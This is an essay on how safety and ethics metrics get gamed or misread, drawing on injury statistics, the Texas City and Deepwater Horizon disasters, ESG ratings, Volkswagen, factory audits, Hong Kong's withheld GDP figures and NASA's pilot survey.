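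People hold stronger opinions about incentive schemes than the evidence supports. Lipscomb's 2013 survey of 1,020 carpentry apprentices, which Kyung and colleagues include in their review, found less injury reporting where employers disciplined people who got hurt. But the review also lists rewards for having no injuries among the factors associated with more reporting, the opposite of what Campbell's law would suggest. This is a single survey taken at one point in time, and employers who run reward schemes may also be better organised and make reporting easier, so it can't show what would happen if an employer introduced a bonus. It does suggest that punishing injured workers suppresses reporting more reliably than rewarding workers for having no injuries.

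Luck is the other reason to distrust a change in the injury rate. Suppose a site with 100 workers averages three recordable injuries a year when nothing about its safety changes. If injuries happen independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The first row of this table gives the chances for that site, rounded to the nearest percent, and the second row gives them for a site that averages one and a half injuries a year.

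| Injuries in the log | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 a year | 5% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 1.5 a year | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

Suppose the company pays a bonus to any site with no more than one injury. An unchanged site has a 20% chance of winning it. If the company owns 50 such sites, about ten managers will collect the bonus without having made their sites safer, and about nine will have to explain five or more injuries. A manager who halves the danger, which moves the site to the second row, still has a 44% chance of missing the bonus.

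The second row also describes a site that is as dangerous as before, but where each injury now has a 50% chance of not being logged. The two sites have the same probability of reporting any given number of injuries, so the company cannot tell from the counts alone which one it has, no matter how many years of data it collects.

Luck matters less as the numbers grow. If the chemical plant's twenty injuries last year matched its long-run average, luck alone would reduce the count to twelve or fewer only about one year in 25. After such a drop, the directors can reasonably assume that something has changed, but they can't tell from the count whether the plant became safer or recorded fewer of its injuries.

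Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted a model to each company's past rates, tested how well it predicted later ones, and attributed 96% to 98% of the variation to chance. Past rates became reasonably predictive only with more than 100 months of data. By their calculation, a site with one injury in 200,000 hours should report its rate as a range from 0.18 to 5.66. To state a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 full-time employees. They conclude that companies using the rate to evaluate performance are probably rewarding random variation.

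The figure of 96% to 98% may be slightly too high. A model based on past rates can't predict the effect of a new manager or a better scaffold, so some of the variation it classes as random could be real change. The share due to chance must also depend on how many hours a company works. But even without the model, yearly comparisons between small sites are close to worthless because the counts are so small.

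Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between a company's injury rate and its deaths. If that is right, a falling injury rate is weak evidence that workers are less likely to be killed. Deaths are so rare that a study of ten companies could easily miss a weak association, but two of the worst industrial accidents of recent decades also support the finding.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

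On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour ignited, probably when a pickup truck backfired. The explosion and fires injured 180 people and killed 15, all contractors working in and around temporary trailers near the stack.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its 2007 report that the refinery's very low personal injury rate had given BP a misleading picture. BP measured and rewarded personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and similar accidents, far more than process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety metric in the refinery's bonus plan was a version of the recordable injury rate that left out deaths. Safety made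 up 10% of the bonus, and cost categories made up half.

In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a senior executive that the recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Three people died at the site that year, and BP still raised the site's bonuses. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage the site. A BP vice-president said afterwards that executives had considered stepping in but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

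A lot of this was a bad metric rather than gaming. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker accepted that BP had achieved significant improvements in personal injury rates, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The mistake was to treat those improvements as evidence about the risk of explosions. But there was gaming too. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The same plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Consultants who surveyed the workforce found that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them "on their current watch", whereas the results of neglected equipment might appear after they had moved on. This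 added a temptation to the plant manager's choice between slips and pressure vessels.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling for BP. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012), a summary of preliminary findings, records that company executives had flown to the rig that day partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time incidents, meaning injuries that keep someone off work. At Texas City, too, the contractors had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record.

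The paperwork also focused narrowly on personal safety. The document that was supposed to reconcile the two companies' safety controls covered six personal safety issues, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but not loss of control of the well. A risk assessment of the rig in 2004 made 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts. When the well blew out, the crew was removing one of the main barriers against a blowout. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) reports that the hazards on the generic instruction sheet for that job were mainly small spills of drilling mud, which might go overboard or make the floor slippery.

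Transocean's top managers received safety bonuses for 2010. After the Gulf disaster, the company gave itself a score of zero on its recordable-injury metric, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that its score on a second metric, for the potential severity of incidents, was good enough for a payout. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that, when the board presented its preliminary findings, BP said it had made substantial changes since the accident. Transocean said it was gratified that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, but the board's criticism was about efforts to prevent the spill.

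The inquiries into these two disasters show that a good injury rate can coexist with badly neglected major hazards, and can reassure senior people enough that they leave those hazards alone. Two disasters can't prove that low injury rates are a warning sign, because investigators chose these sites after they had exploded, and plenty of companies with low injury rates have never had a major accident. The obvious remedy is to measure the hazards directly, for example by counting overdue equipment inspections. The board has recommended this since Texas City, and ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026) promotes checks of whether workers have effective controls against high-energy hazards. But people can game these measures too. At Texas City, staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had carried out.

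### Ways of detecting gaming

Bunching is the most convincing statistical sign of gaming when a target has a cut-off. It appeared in China's death figures, New Zealand's emergency departments and the response times of English ambulance services. A sharp break at the cut-off is strong evidence that someone is steering the results, but some of the steering may be real last-minute effort, as with the New Zealand spikes. Comparing dates and categories helps to distinguish gaming from effort, as it did in China, where the break was missing in September and smallest for the deaths that were hardest to hide. The method needs many results, so a company with one plant and one target can't use it, and it can't detect gaming far from the cut-off.

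A more direct approach is to compare the metric with an independent record, such as hospital admissions, compensation claims or an anonymous survey. Suppose a local clinic treated ten of the chemical plant's workers for injuries that belonged in the log, but only five of those injuries were logged. The log seems to include about half of all injuries, so its twelve entries imply a total of about 24. That is close to the bad scenario from the start, in which 25 people got hurt and there was no real improvement. With only ten patients, however, the share of injuries logged could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%, which implies between 16 and about 50 injuries. That range only just excludes the good scenario, in which 15 people got hurt.

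Real comparisons have similar difficulties. *Traumatic injuries among Alaska's young workers* linked cases across four data systems but could not calculate injury rates because adequate employment figures did not exist. It also cites a Canadian study in which 27% of young workers who had lost work time to an injury told neither their employer nor a doctor. Those injuries would be missing from both the company's log and the clinic's files, so the two records could agree and still be wrong. A survey can find some of these injuries. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a study of a Korean semiconductor company, found far more workers in pain than the 445 the company's clinic was managing.

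A gap between two records shows that events are missing and roughly how many, but not why. An investigator still has to check whether the gap widens when more depends on the figures, or is wider at sites where a bonus is at risk. If what was measured still exists, an investigator can also measure it again, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

Changes in the rules provide another kind of evidence. If a metric jumps in the month when a bonus begins, and similar sites without the bonus don't change, the bonus is the likely cause. At Texas City, the share of process safety action items that staff closed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the rate had been falling since 2003, when the measure was removed from the bonus formula. Staff had evidently been responding to the bonus, but the closure rate would be the same whether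 they had been fixing more problems or closing more items without fixing anything.

It is similarly unclear whether China's promotion rules made work safer. Fisman and Wang estimate that a "no safety, no promotion" rule cut the chance of exceeding a ceiling by about ten percentage points, from an average of 19%, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Local officials may have worked harder on safety, or they may have found it easier to collude with their superiors because they now wanted low numbers just as much. Results already below the ceiling were similar with and without the rule, so it mainly affected provinces that would otherwise have exceeded the ceiling.

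Fisman and Wang also used the start of the programme to look for the opposite kind of gaming, in which provinces overstate deaths. A province's reported deaths strongly predicted its ceiling for the following year, so a very good year would bring a tougher target. Economists call this a ratchet effect, and it gives officials a reason to avoid looking too successful. If provinces had padded their figures for this reason, very large falls in deaths should have become rarer after 2004. In industrial deaths outside coal mining, the one category with earlier data, very large falls were just as common as before, while increases became less common.

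Safety managers often use a fourth method, comparing the number of minor injuries with the number of serious ones. It is based on the "safety pyramid", which the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich popularised in the twentieth century. According to this theory, accidents of different severity occur in fixed proportions and have the same causes. On that view, a company with several deaths and hardly any minor injuries must be hiding the minor ones.

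The ratio of injuries to deaths may not be fixed, however. Hallowell and colleagues found that injuries and deaths followed different patterns, which undermines both the test and the hope that preventing cuts will prevent deaths. Chance can also produce an odd ratio. Suppose an industry has a thousand recordable injuries for every death, and a company reports two deaths and 200 injuries. It appears to have hidden 1,800 injuries. But an honest company with 200 injuries has about a 2% chance of two or more deaths, so among 300 such companies, about five would look this suspicious in a year. The "best ever" injury rate at Texas City in a year with three deaths is therefore a good reason to check the injury log, but not proof that anyone falsified it. An odd ratio is stronger evidence when it covers a whole country, as with China's suspiciously low death rates, because chance has less effect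 on large numbers.

Evidence of real improvement has to come from outside the metric too. An outsider should be able to inspect the cause, such as new guards on the cutting machines, and the gain should also appear in records that the people under pressure don't keep. The amount of work matters as well, because a mine that digs half as much coal will probably have fewer accidents even if it is no safer per tonne. Fisman and Wang lacked this information, so their study can establish manipulation but not how much of the 45% fall was real. The estimated fall in deaths under England's four-hour hospital target is stronger evidence of real improvement, because the target did not reward it and hospital staff would have found it much harder to fake than a shorter waiting time.

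## What makes ethics harder to measure honestly than safety?

Deaths are a useful check on safety figures because nearly everyone agrees they are bad and people outside the organisation usually notice them. A company can misclassify a fatal accident, but it can't easily hide one from the victim's family, the hospital and the police. Most ethical failures lack such a check. When a sales manager bribes a customer's purchasing officer, both gain and have reason to keep quiet, and the competitor that lost the contract may never find out why.

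People also disagree about what ethical conduct includes. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) contrasts credit ratings with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance. A credit rating concerns whether a borrower will default, which is a fairly clear event. ESG ratings have no such event to predict and rest on values that differ between people and change over time. Two investors could agree on every fact about an arms manufacturer and still grade it differently.

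Ethics is harder to measure than safety, but only by degree. Safety can also be hard to measure, since a refinery can go decades without an explosion, and some ethical wrongs leave good evidence, such as wages missing from a worker's bank account. Fines and court judgments are outcomes too, but they often arrive years late and cover only detected misconduct, so they can rise because enforcement improved. An organisation that wants an annual ethics figure therefore tends to count activities, such as courses completed, policies adopted and hotline calls.

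### Training courses and hotline calls

Volkswagen had impressive figures for compliance activity in the year of its emissions scandal. In September 2015, American regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. According to Volkswagen's annual report for 2015, about 193,000 employees took part in compliance training that year. The code of conduct was part of annual reviews and so affected performance-related pay. An outside audit firm had recently confirmed that the internal audit units it examined fully met the professional standard.

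An employee who clicks through a course on the code of conduct adds one to the training total whether or not the course changes anything. Training may well be more common at careful companies, but a compliance department can raise the total without making the company more careful, just as head office could tidy every workshop without preventing any accidents.

Hotline calls are harder still to interpret. Volkswagen pays two outside lawyers to receive confidential reports of wrongdoing. According to Volkswagen's report for 2014, they passed on 51 reports that year. They passed on 79 in 2015. Misconduct may have increased, or the scandal may have made people more willing to speak up. The company had also opened an online channel in 2014 and had expanded its description of what people could report from mainly corruption to include human rights violations and other ethical misconduct.

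As with the injury log, the number of calls depends on how much misconduct staff report as well as how much occurs. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a year and staff report a quarter of them, making ten calls. The next year it gets twenty calls. There may have been 80 incidents with a quarter reported again, or only 25 with four in five reported. Calls doubled either way, but in the second case misconduct fell by more than a third.

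Managers under pressure will predictably want to lower injury counts, but it isn't clear whether more or fewer calls to an ethics hotline would be an improvement. A board that rewards low call numbers gives managers a reason to discourage callers, and one that rewards high numbers may get a lot of logged complaints about minor matters, such as the canteen.

The best evidence favours reading a high number of internal reports as good news. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The relationship seems to reverse for reports made to outsiders. *Research*, an article about the study from the hotline provider NAVEX, cites an earlier study in which external whistleblowing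 was followed by more lawsuits and worse performance.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that a large number of internal reports reflects managers trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but well-run companies probably attract more reports and fewer lawsuits for other reasons too, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that an extra hundred reports would prevent any lawsuits. The correlation is also an average across companies, so a director can't use it to tell why one company's reports rose from 51 to 79. The companies in the study were presumably not paying anyone to raise the number of reports, and the correlation might not hold if they did.

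### Six ratings of the same company

Investors who don't want to interpret all these counts themselves can buy an ESG rating that combines them. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the ratings that six prominent agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Agreement was lowest on governance, which concerns how a company is run, where the correlation averaged 0.30. The results for 2017 were very similar.

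Suppose one agency rates a company two standard deviations above average, roughly in the top 2%. If ratings follow a bell curve, a second agency whose ratings have a correlation of 0.54 with the first's will on average rate the company only about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and there is a one in ten chance that it will rate the company below average. For governance ratings, that chance is about one in four.

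Berg and colleagues then sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Measuring the same thing differently accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour cases in court. A company whose workers were too frightened to leave or sue would do well on both measures. Another 38% came from covering different things, as when one agency considers lobbying and another does not, and only 6% came from weighting the categories differently. The study also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others.

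Disagreement on this scale makes ratings a poor basis for targets. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one rating might improve that rating and neglect other important issues. A company can also advertise only its most favourable rating.

Volkswagen's record shows that agreement between raters would not have been enough. On 11 September 2015, Volkswagen announced that it had again ranked first among 33 car companies in the review behind the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices. It had scored 91 out of 100, with full marks for codes of conduct, compliance and anti-corruption, and for climate strategy. A week later, American regulators issued the company a notice of violation. The index owners removed Volkswagen effective 6 October, according to the announcement reproduced in Autoblog's *VW stock delisted from Dow Jones Sustainability Index* (2015).

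Other assessors rated Volkswagen just as highly. Its report for 2014 lists a Carbon Disclosure Project score of 99 out of 100 for disclosure, an A for performance, and places in several ethical indices. The agencies could hardly have been expected to take engines apart, and one scandal can't show how often they are wrong. But the emissions fraud came to light after engineers measured the cars' exhaust on the road, and there was no comparable way to re-measure a perfect mark for compliance.

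Volkswagen's marks seem to illustrate a general pattern. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, used data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022 to separate what companies promise from what they do. Their "aspiration" score covers reporting, policies, protocols and targets, and their "performance" score covers controversies and results such as emissions and injuries. They checked both scores against American pollution records and found that companies with larger toxic releases had lower performance scores, while aspiration scores were unrelated to the releases.

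Companies whose aspiration scores were one standard deviation higher had ESG ratings 0.19 to 0.55 standard deviations higher, depending on which of four agencies rated them. Performance had no relationship with two of the agencies' ratings and a very slight negative one with the other two. Companies with policies and targets on carbon emissions scored 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their actual emissions made almost no difference to their scores.

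Bams and van der Kroft don't regard this as a flaw, since a forward-looking rating might reasonably give credit for plans. But in their data, companies that received larger environmental fines had higher aspiration scores. They suggest that companies launch new commitments to soften the effect of a scandal. If so, scandals may raise some companies' ratings.

### Bonuses for meeting ethical targets

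Companies increasingly pay executives for ESG performance as well. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, read the pay disclosures that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, published in 2023. They found that 315 of the companies, or 63%, tied some executive pay to targets for things such as employee diversity, worker safety and carbon emissions. Nearly all of these targets were part of the annual bonus. Executives hit them far more often than they hit financial targets in the same bonus plans:

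| Result for the year | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every target | 76% | 44% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

A tenth of Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus for the 2022 financial year depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. The following year it paid 110%, citing, among other reasons, layoffs carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect". It is unclear what evidence would have shown that he had missed that target.

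A high success rate might mean that executives worked hard, that boards set easy targets or that somebody manipulated the results. Badawi and Bartlett lean towards easy targets as the explanation. Companies that met all their ESG targets did not generally go on to improve their ESG ratings, and more of their shareholders voted against the executives' pay. The ratings are weak evidence because they respond little to results. The votes are stronger evidence, since companies that met all their financial targets saw no such opposition.

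Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed a safety target, typically one based on the recordable injury rate that American employers must calculate under federal rules. EOG Resources, an oil and gas company, beat its targets for emissions, gas capture and oil spills but missed the one for injuries. The diversity targets that executives missed also often involved hiring statistics that the company had to report to a regulator.

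That fits the idea that ethics targets are easier to satisfy because they are vaguer, but there are other possible reasons. Safety targets may simply be common, particularly in the energy and utility industries, where most companies with a missed target had missed one on safety. Injury rates also depend heavily on luck, so some honest managers will miss their targets in a bad year. Even so, the board can't quietly declare an injury target met when an executive has missed it.

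Later evidence suggests the overall gap is less universal. In a 2025 update, Badawi and Bartlett used a language model to read the disclosures of 1,719 smaller American companies. Only about 24% of them used ESG-linked pay, and their executives met the targets less often. Companies in financial distress were more likely to set ESG targets but less likely to pay out on them. Badawi and Bartlett call this tentative evidence against the view that the targets are greenwashing, a way for companies to look more responsible than they are. The consultancy WTW found in *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025) that ESG payouts were broadly in line with financial ones, except in North American annual bonuses, where they were notably higher. It also found that qualitative ESG metrics tended to produce higher bonuses than quantitative ones. Boards' discretion therefore probably explains more of the gap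 than anything specific to environmental or social goals.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Clothing brands and retailers that buy from distant factories rely on social audits, in which inspectors visit a factory and check its working conditions against a code. On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a standard that covers nine areas including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety. On 11 September the factory burned down. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) put the death toll at over 250, while *Q & A* (2012), a statement from Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, put it at nearly 300. A press report reproduced in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Business & Human Rights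 Resource Centre) described barred windows and a single open exit.

RINA maintained that the factory complied with the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed in between. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, quotes Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, as saying that fire extinguishers were installed only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true of the extinguishers. If the factory knew when to expect the auditors, the auditors could have accurately recorded what they saw and still learned little about an ordinary working day.

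The German retailer KiK bought from the factory. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, it said that an independent auditor had visited four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. KiK would have seen findings fall to zero if the factory had fixed its problems, but also if the managers had learned what auditors looked for.

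The fire exposed a failure in health and safety, which a visitor can check by trying the doors and counting the exits. No comparable event would have shown whether the certificate was right about wages or child labour. To find out whether supervisors threaten workers, an auditor has to ask the workers, who may depend on those supervisors for their jobs.

Research suggests that audit results depend a good deal on the auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, when their team was all-male, less experienced or less trained, or when the supplier paid for the audit. According to *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of findings on supply-chain auditors, those with more training in auditing found more violations, but those with more general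 education did not find significantly more.

A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed what the auditor criticised last time. When an all-male or poorly trained team finds fewer, it is more likely that the team missed things or that workers told it less than that the factory was better run, unless companies send such teams to easier sites. A brand that ranks its suppliers by violations is therefore partly ranking the audit teams, and a factory manager who can influence who visits can improve the score without changing the factory.

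### Are imperfect ethics metrics still worth having?

Defenders of these metrics can accept most of this and still argue that a flawed figure is better than none, because it forces companies to disclose information and lets outsiders compare them. The case for comparison is stronger than the disagreement between raters suggests. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain real information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. Averaging the ratings should help to extract it. If each rating were a company's true quality plus an error independent of the other agencies' errors, the average of six ratings with a typical pairwise correlation of 0.54 would correlate at about 0.94 with true quality.

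The agencies' errors are probably not independent. If all six give credit for a well-written code of conduct, averaging their ratings gives a very precise measure of how well companies write codes rather than how ethically they behave, and Volkswagen would still have scored well.

The argument for disclosure depends on whether companies do what they say they will. Bams and van der Kroft tested this by comparing companies' performance with their aspirations from the previous four years. Overall, those aspirations predicted better performance, most clearly in green investment, with a smaller effect on carbon emissions. Research summarised in IESE's *ESG-linked executive pay*, which covered nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries, similarly found emerging evidence that carefully structured ESG pay can reduce emissions. But Bams and van der Kroft found little sign that aspirations led to better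 results in business ethics, labour practices, customer welfare or privacy.

They attribute the contrast to investors, who have recently paid much more attention to climate and biodiversity than to business ethics. Measurement could also be responsible. Companies may keep their promises about emissions but neglect those about ethics because outsiders can check only the emissions promises. Or companies may be keeping their ethical promises too, but the available data on ethical results may be too poor to show it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives the defenders good support on the environment and very little on ethics.

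Regulators could try to make ESG ratings more uniform. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. In a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects agencies to keep disagreeing because ESG has no single measurable outcome, and favours standardising what companies disclose instead of how agencies interpret it. The European Union's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings similarly requires agencies to reveal more about their methods but lets them choose those methods.

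The pay data offer some support for standard disclosure, since the targets executives missed were concentrated among those based on officially defined figures. Standard disclosure suits facts a company can count, such as how many women it employs as managers. It is much less useful for bribery or retaliation against people who complain, because even an honest company may not know how often these happen.

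## What do historical cases of withheld statistics show?

An authority that expects people to misuse a figure can refuse to produce it or refuse to share it. These refusals work in different ways, though people tend to call them all secrecy. If the chemical company's head office is uneasy about giving each plant an overall safety score, it can decide not to calculate one, so that nobody can base decisions on it. It can calculate the score and hide the formula from the plant managers, which is a form of opacity. Or it can show the managers everything and hide the results from the workers and the neighbours. Governments have tried both not collecting figures and hiding results, and the best-known defence of not collecting them comes from Hong Kong.

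### Hong Kong without national income figures

In the 1960s Hong Kong, then a British colony, was growing fast but had no official estimate of the size of its economy. Most rich countries already published national income statistics such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Sir John Cowperthwaite, did not want them. When the economist Milton Friedman visited in the early 1960s, he asked why there was so little information. Neil Monnery, who wrote a book about Cowperthwaite, quotes Friedman's account in a post for LSE Business Review. According to Friedman, Cowperthwaite had refused civil servants' requests for the data because he believed publishing it would create pressure to use it for intervention in the economy.

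According to Monnery, much of the demand for the figures came from civil servants in London, who were also pressing Hong Kong to raise its low taxes. Members of the colony's own Legislative Council also wanted them. Cowperthwaite appointed an expert to study the question. In 1969, seven years later, somebody asked why there was still no report, and Cowperthwaite replied that the delay showed "the intractability of the problem". Monnery adds that Cowperthwaite had played a significant part in the delay. The report came out that December. Three months later, a member complained that the Council had not yet heard from the expert, and Cowperthwaite offered to send a copy of the report.

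The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Report of Proceedings* (1970) records that exchange and Cowperthwaite's full reasons. He argued that national income figures were very inexact even in the most sophisticated countries, and did not mean much even for comparing economies. Other governments needed them, he said, because they taxed heavily and intervened a lot, and so had to judge the effects of their policies. Hong Kong's government had too little leverage over the economy to need them. He also thought the figures might do harm if they led, "by a reversal of cause and effect", to policies designed to act on the economy directly. He had some grounds for this fear, since one of the members asking for the figures had said openly that they would help in planning economic policy.

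Cowperthwaite also objected to the cost, about HK$500,000 a year. That was roughly one dollar in every 4,000 that the government expected to spend that year, so the budget alone was a weak reason to refuse. The stronger objection was that businesses would have to spend time filling in forms. He still considered national accounts a proper subject for academics, and he offered them the government's help.

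Cowperthwaite's worry about cause and effect resembles Goodhart's law, but it concerns a different danger from under-reported injuries. He feared that London, the Council and the public would start judging the government by GDP, and that the government would then try to raise it. He was not worried that firms or statisticians would send in false returns. A government can raise GDP without falsifying anything, because national accounts value most public services at what they cost. Hiring a thousand clerks raises measured output even if they do nothing useful. In the terms used for the chemical plant, the government would have been the agent and its critics the principal. The case therefore offers no evidence on whether withholding a figure makes the people who supply the data more honest.

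Cowperthwaite's views were also changing at this time on the government's regular five-year forecast of its revenue and spending, which members of the Council could see but the public could not. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Report of Proceedings* (1969), the government withheld the forecast from the public because it involved a lot of guesswork and people might mistake its status and purpose. The forecast's first page warned that it was not a development plan or a financial target, but Cowperthwaite complained that one member had still misunderstood it.

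A year later Cowperthwaite read out the main spending figures in public. Critics had accused the government of expanding services too slowly, and he thought they had little idea how much expansion existing policies already implied. Those policies would raise annual spending from HK$2,100 million to HK$3,200 million by 1973–74. He suggested publishing a forecast every year from then on. Although he had thought a published GDP figure would distort policy, he had found that leaving the spending forecast unpublished distorted the debate.

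The 1970 debate also casts some doubt on how much the missing GDP figure restrained anyone. The government had a large budget surplus, which members and commentators cited as evidence that it could afford to do more. Cowperthwaite answered that part of the growth in revenue came from inflation abroad and was worth less in real terms than it looked. Price-adjusted national accounts would have helped the Council check that claim.

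### Did withholding help Hong Kong grow?

Official estimates began soon after Cowperthwaite retired in 1971. Government Information Services' *Daily Information Bulletin* (1973) announced the government's "first-ever" estimates of GDP, which officials had presented to the Council on 28 February 1973. The estimates were HK$10,890 million for 1966 and HK$19,597 million for 1971, an average rise of about 13% a year. An accompanying report included a guess that "possibly rather more than half" of the increase was real growth and the rest was higher prices.

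The statisticians had to work from readily available information on spending, and warned that Hong Kong's economic statistics were not yet well developed. In October, according to another *Daily Information Bulletin* (1973), the new Financial Secretary described a full set of accounts as "a continuing task" that largely depended on recruiting qualified staff. This difficulty was one result of the government's long refusal to collect the figures. A government that has never collected a figure has to find the people and records before it can publish it, whereas a hidden figure can be released the next day.

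Hong Kong's growth is poor evidence for withholding statistics, although Cowperthwaite's admirers can point to it. Monnery writes that Hong Kong's GDP per head rose from less than a third of Britain's after the Second World War to 40% more than Britain's in recent years. But Hong Kong also had low taxes, free trade, budget surpluses and very little regulation of markets, any of which could have mattered more. It was still much poorer than Britain in 1973, so it overtook Britain while publishing GDP figures. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew very fast in the same decades with national accounts and a good deal of government planning.

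Hong Kong's growth record shows that an economy can do well without its government measuring national income, but not what the government would have done with the figures in 1963. The years after 1973 are a slightly better test, because the colony then had GDP statistics and its government still taxed lightly by international standards. Publishing the figures evidently did not lead to the kind of intervention Cowperthwaite feared, although the risk may have been greater a decade earlier, when London was pressing for higher taxes.

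### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA, the American space agency, also researches aviation. Between April 2001 and December 2004 it paid for interviews with about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 pilots of private and other non-airline aircraft about safety problems they had encountered in the air and on the ground. The project cost $11.3 million, according to AIN's *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007). NASA closed it in early 2005 without publishing the results.

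The Associated Press spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA gave its final refusal in September 2007, in a letter quoted in AviationPros' *Pilots poll offers unsettling views on safety*. Thomas Luedtke, a senior NASA official, wrote that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," the airlines and other aviation companies, and he also cited the pilots' confidentiality. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot survey on safety* reports that NASA told its contractor to return the data and purge its own files, and that a House of Representatives committee ordered the agency not to destroy anything.

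The Associated Press nevertheless learned the survey's findings from people familiar with it. Near collisions in the air and runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, seemed to happen far more often than government monitoring had indicated, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The survey may have got the size of the gap wrong, because at least four pilots could usually report the same near collision between two airliners, and people misremember dates. But official monitoring can miss events too, so by withholding the results NASA also withheld an independent check on other safety figures.

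In its letter refusing to release its pilot safety survey, NASA said the public might react badly to the information. That reasoning would justify hiding almost any bad safety record. AVweb's *NASA Faces Congressional Inquiry Over Pilot Safety Survey* reports that Brad Miller, a member of the House committee, pointed out that harm to the industry's image did not appear to be among the legal grounds for refusing a request. NASA would have had a better argument if it had said that publishing safety results can encourage gaming, since an airline that expects embarrassment may press its pilots to report less next time. Even that argument would have been weak here, because the interviews had already stopped and the survey neither asked pilots which airline they worked for nor ranked airlines.

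NASA's head, Michael Griffin, soon disowned the letter's wording and promised to release the data, but insisted that the agency still had a legal duty to protect the pilots and any commercial information given in confidence. The concern for the pilots was legitimate. Some had mentioned an airline without being asked, and according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up*, NASA officials said that this, combined with an airport and the pilot's flying experience, might identify a pilot. But NASA had found only a few such references by then. It had also given the raw data to the House committee, so independent people could study the full answers without exposing the pilots.

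NASA released its pilot survey data to the public on 31 December 2007, three years after the last interviews. A Washington Post editorial quoted in NASA Watch's *Air Safety Survey Update* complained that the 16,208 pages came with no interpretation and in a format that outsiders would find very difficult to analyse. AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) called the data heavily redacted and reported that NASA did not intend to analyse it. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists said officials had removed several components essential to scientific analysis.

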